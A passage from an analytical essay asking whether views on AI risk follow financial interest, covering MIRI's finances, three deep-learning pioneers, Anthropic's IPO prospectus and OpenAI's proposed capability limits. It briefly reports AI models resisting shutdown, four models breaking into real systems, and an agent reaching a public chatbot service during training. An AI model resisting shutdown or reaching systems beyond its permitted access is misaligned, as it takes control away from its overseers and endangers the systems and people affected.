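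The accounts also complicate the claim that Yudkowsky's income depended on keeping donors frightened. In 2024 MIRI received $595,907 in donations, slightly less than it paid him alone. It was drawing on reserves, mostly from 2021. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it still had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, so it could have kept paying him for a time without any donations.

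Bouchard has a point over a longer period. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together these gifts would cover about two and a half years of spending at the 2024 rate. The donors presumably gave because they shared MIRI's fears.

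Someone's financial interest in a belief, though, depends on how their pay compares with what they would earn after giving it up. Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, wrote that OpenAI offered researchers on its risk team $310,000 to $460,000 to start, and probably another $500,000 in shares. Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google, so he could very likely have earned more by leaving. What Yudkowsky could earn is harder to judge, though Barnett thought he could easily find $600,000 elsewhere. Another person in the discussion valued Yudkowsky's and Soares's experience at more than $1 million a year to an AI company, while a third doubted that Yudkowsky could do an entry-level research job at one.

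Kwa had said that, when he was "basically an unproductive intern at MIRI", he earned nearly as much as Soares. A commenter called David T observed that hardly any other charity pays like this. Compared with people who work on malaria or factory farming, both MIRI's staff and Mechanize's founders benefit from the belief that AI is about to transform the world. That shared interest could bias both sides towards expecting powerful AI soon, but it gives no reason to trust one over the other on whether such AI would be dangerous.

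Michael Dickens said that a donor had specifically requested Yudkowsky's salary so that Yudkowsky could afford to announce that AI wasn't dangerous after all. Yudkowsky corrected this on 2 February, saying that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI pay, and understood that part of its purpose was to leave him freer to change his mind. He also said he had changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he turned it from building AI quickly towards making AI safe, and in the early 2020s he decided that the technical work would not finish in time and that MIRI should mainly warn people. But he made both changes because he had become more worried, so they don't show how donors would react if he became less worried.

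### Three changes of position

The careers of three pioneers of deep learning provide a rough test of whether people's views of AI risk change with their pay.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, and said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He had recently concluded that machines might surpass people much sooner than he used to think. By his account, he changed his mind before he left the job, which is the reverse of what the salary argument predicts. His reason for leaving does suggest that a job can restrain what someone says in public. But Hinton also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired anyway. AI had also just improved dramatically, which gave him another reason to change his mind.

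Bengio became much more worried about AI risk in early 2023 while remaining a professor in Montreal, so a change in pay can't explain the change in his view. He has since attributed his earlier dismissal of the danger partly to a wish to feel good about his work. That is a rare admission, but people are poor judges of what has biased them. The wish presumably did not disappear in 2023, and new evidence may have outweighed it. He had also argued against some of LeCun's reassurances in 2019, so his view changed less than a firm sceptic's would have. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit that develops safer AI, which has given him an interest in concluding that the danger is real.

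In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate a cyberattack, LeCun told an alarmed US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. Days later, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company. He has remained a sceptic since leaving. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and that some people at Meta would prefer him not to say so. If his salary at Meta had been responsible for his scepticism, one might have expected it to soften. But he still has a stake in AI, because his new company is developing an alternative to language models and he needs investors to believe that such models are limited.

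None of the three lost his stake in AI while everything else stayed the same, as a proper test would require. They are also famous and financially secure, so they could say things that a junior researcher with a mortgage might not risk saying.

Less famous employees have spoken up too. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). One of the researcher's colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. Being paid by an AI company evidently did not stop either of them from believing in the danger, though Anthropic attracts people who already believe in it.

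### A prospectus that warns of extinction

Semafor also wondered how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's stock market listing would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and abilities that may advance faster than the measures to control them. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

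Commentators disagreed about how much weight to give the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. The State of AI, a news site, argued that talk of catastrophe had previously done Anthropic little harm and helped to distinguish it from competitors, whereas a company can be held liable for what it tells investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) replied, in effect, that the warning was there because securities law requires companies to disclose risks to buyers.

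A company can face lawsuits for inventing or concealing facts in a prospectus, which makes its specific factual statements more reliable. This makes the disclosure that four models broke into real systems valuable. But the threat of lawsuits also makes general warnings less informative, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out but can hardly complain about one it listed. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

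Suppose careful lawyers would include a sentence about extinction 95 per cent of the time if the risk were large and 85 per cent if it were small. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so a reader who began at even odds should move only to 53 per cent confidence that the risk is large. The sentence protects the company, so it isn't a statement against interest.

The warning about AI did not visibly put investors off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and the shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, though nobody knows what they would have fetched without the warning. A passage about Anthropic's own business may be more damaging to the company. Mills reports that Anthropic admits that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models and that this could conflict with safety. Anthropic's reputation rests on being the careful company, so it had more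 to lose from that admission than from a warning about AI in general.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else. That criticism is reasonable, but companies write prospectuses for people buying shares, so what this one omits is poor evidence of what Anthropic believes.

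### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. Before crossing a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

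Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read this as an admission that the companies did not trust themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a global slowdown in June, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both had released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight. The two articles give opposite impressions of the companies' sincerity, but a company can fear a race and still take part because it expects to lose customers and staff if it stops alone.

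OpenAI gave roughly this explanation. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals. The proposal therefore serves OpenAI's interests in one respect, since it would hold the rest of the industry to the same caution. But a company that sincerely feared the danger would want the same thing, so this motive doesn't show whether OpenAI's concern is sincere.

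The charge of regulatory capture fits OpenAI's proposed ceiling on AI ability less well than it fitted the licensing proposals of 2023. An expensive licence hurts small companies most, whereas a ceiling stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. But a ceiling far above OpenAI's present models would let it carry on as before while sounding responsible. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

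The September pause is better evidence of concern than the proposal, because it had already held up OpenAI's work. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI may have paused to fix an immediate problem, whatever its leaders thought about extinction. The proposal would become a statement against interest if OpenAI accepted a first limit low enough to delay its own next model and let someone else do the measuring.
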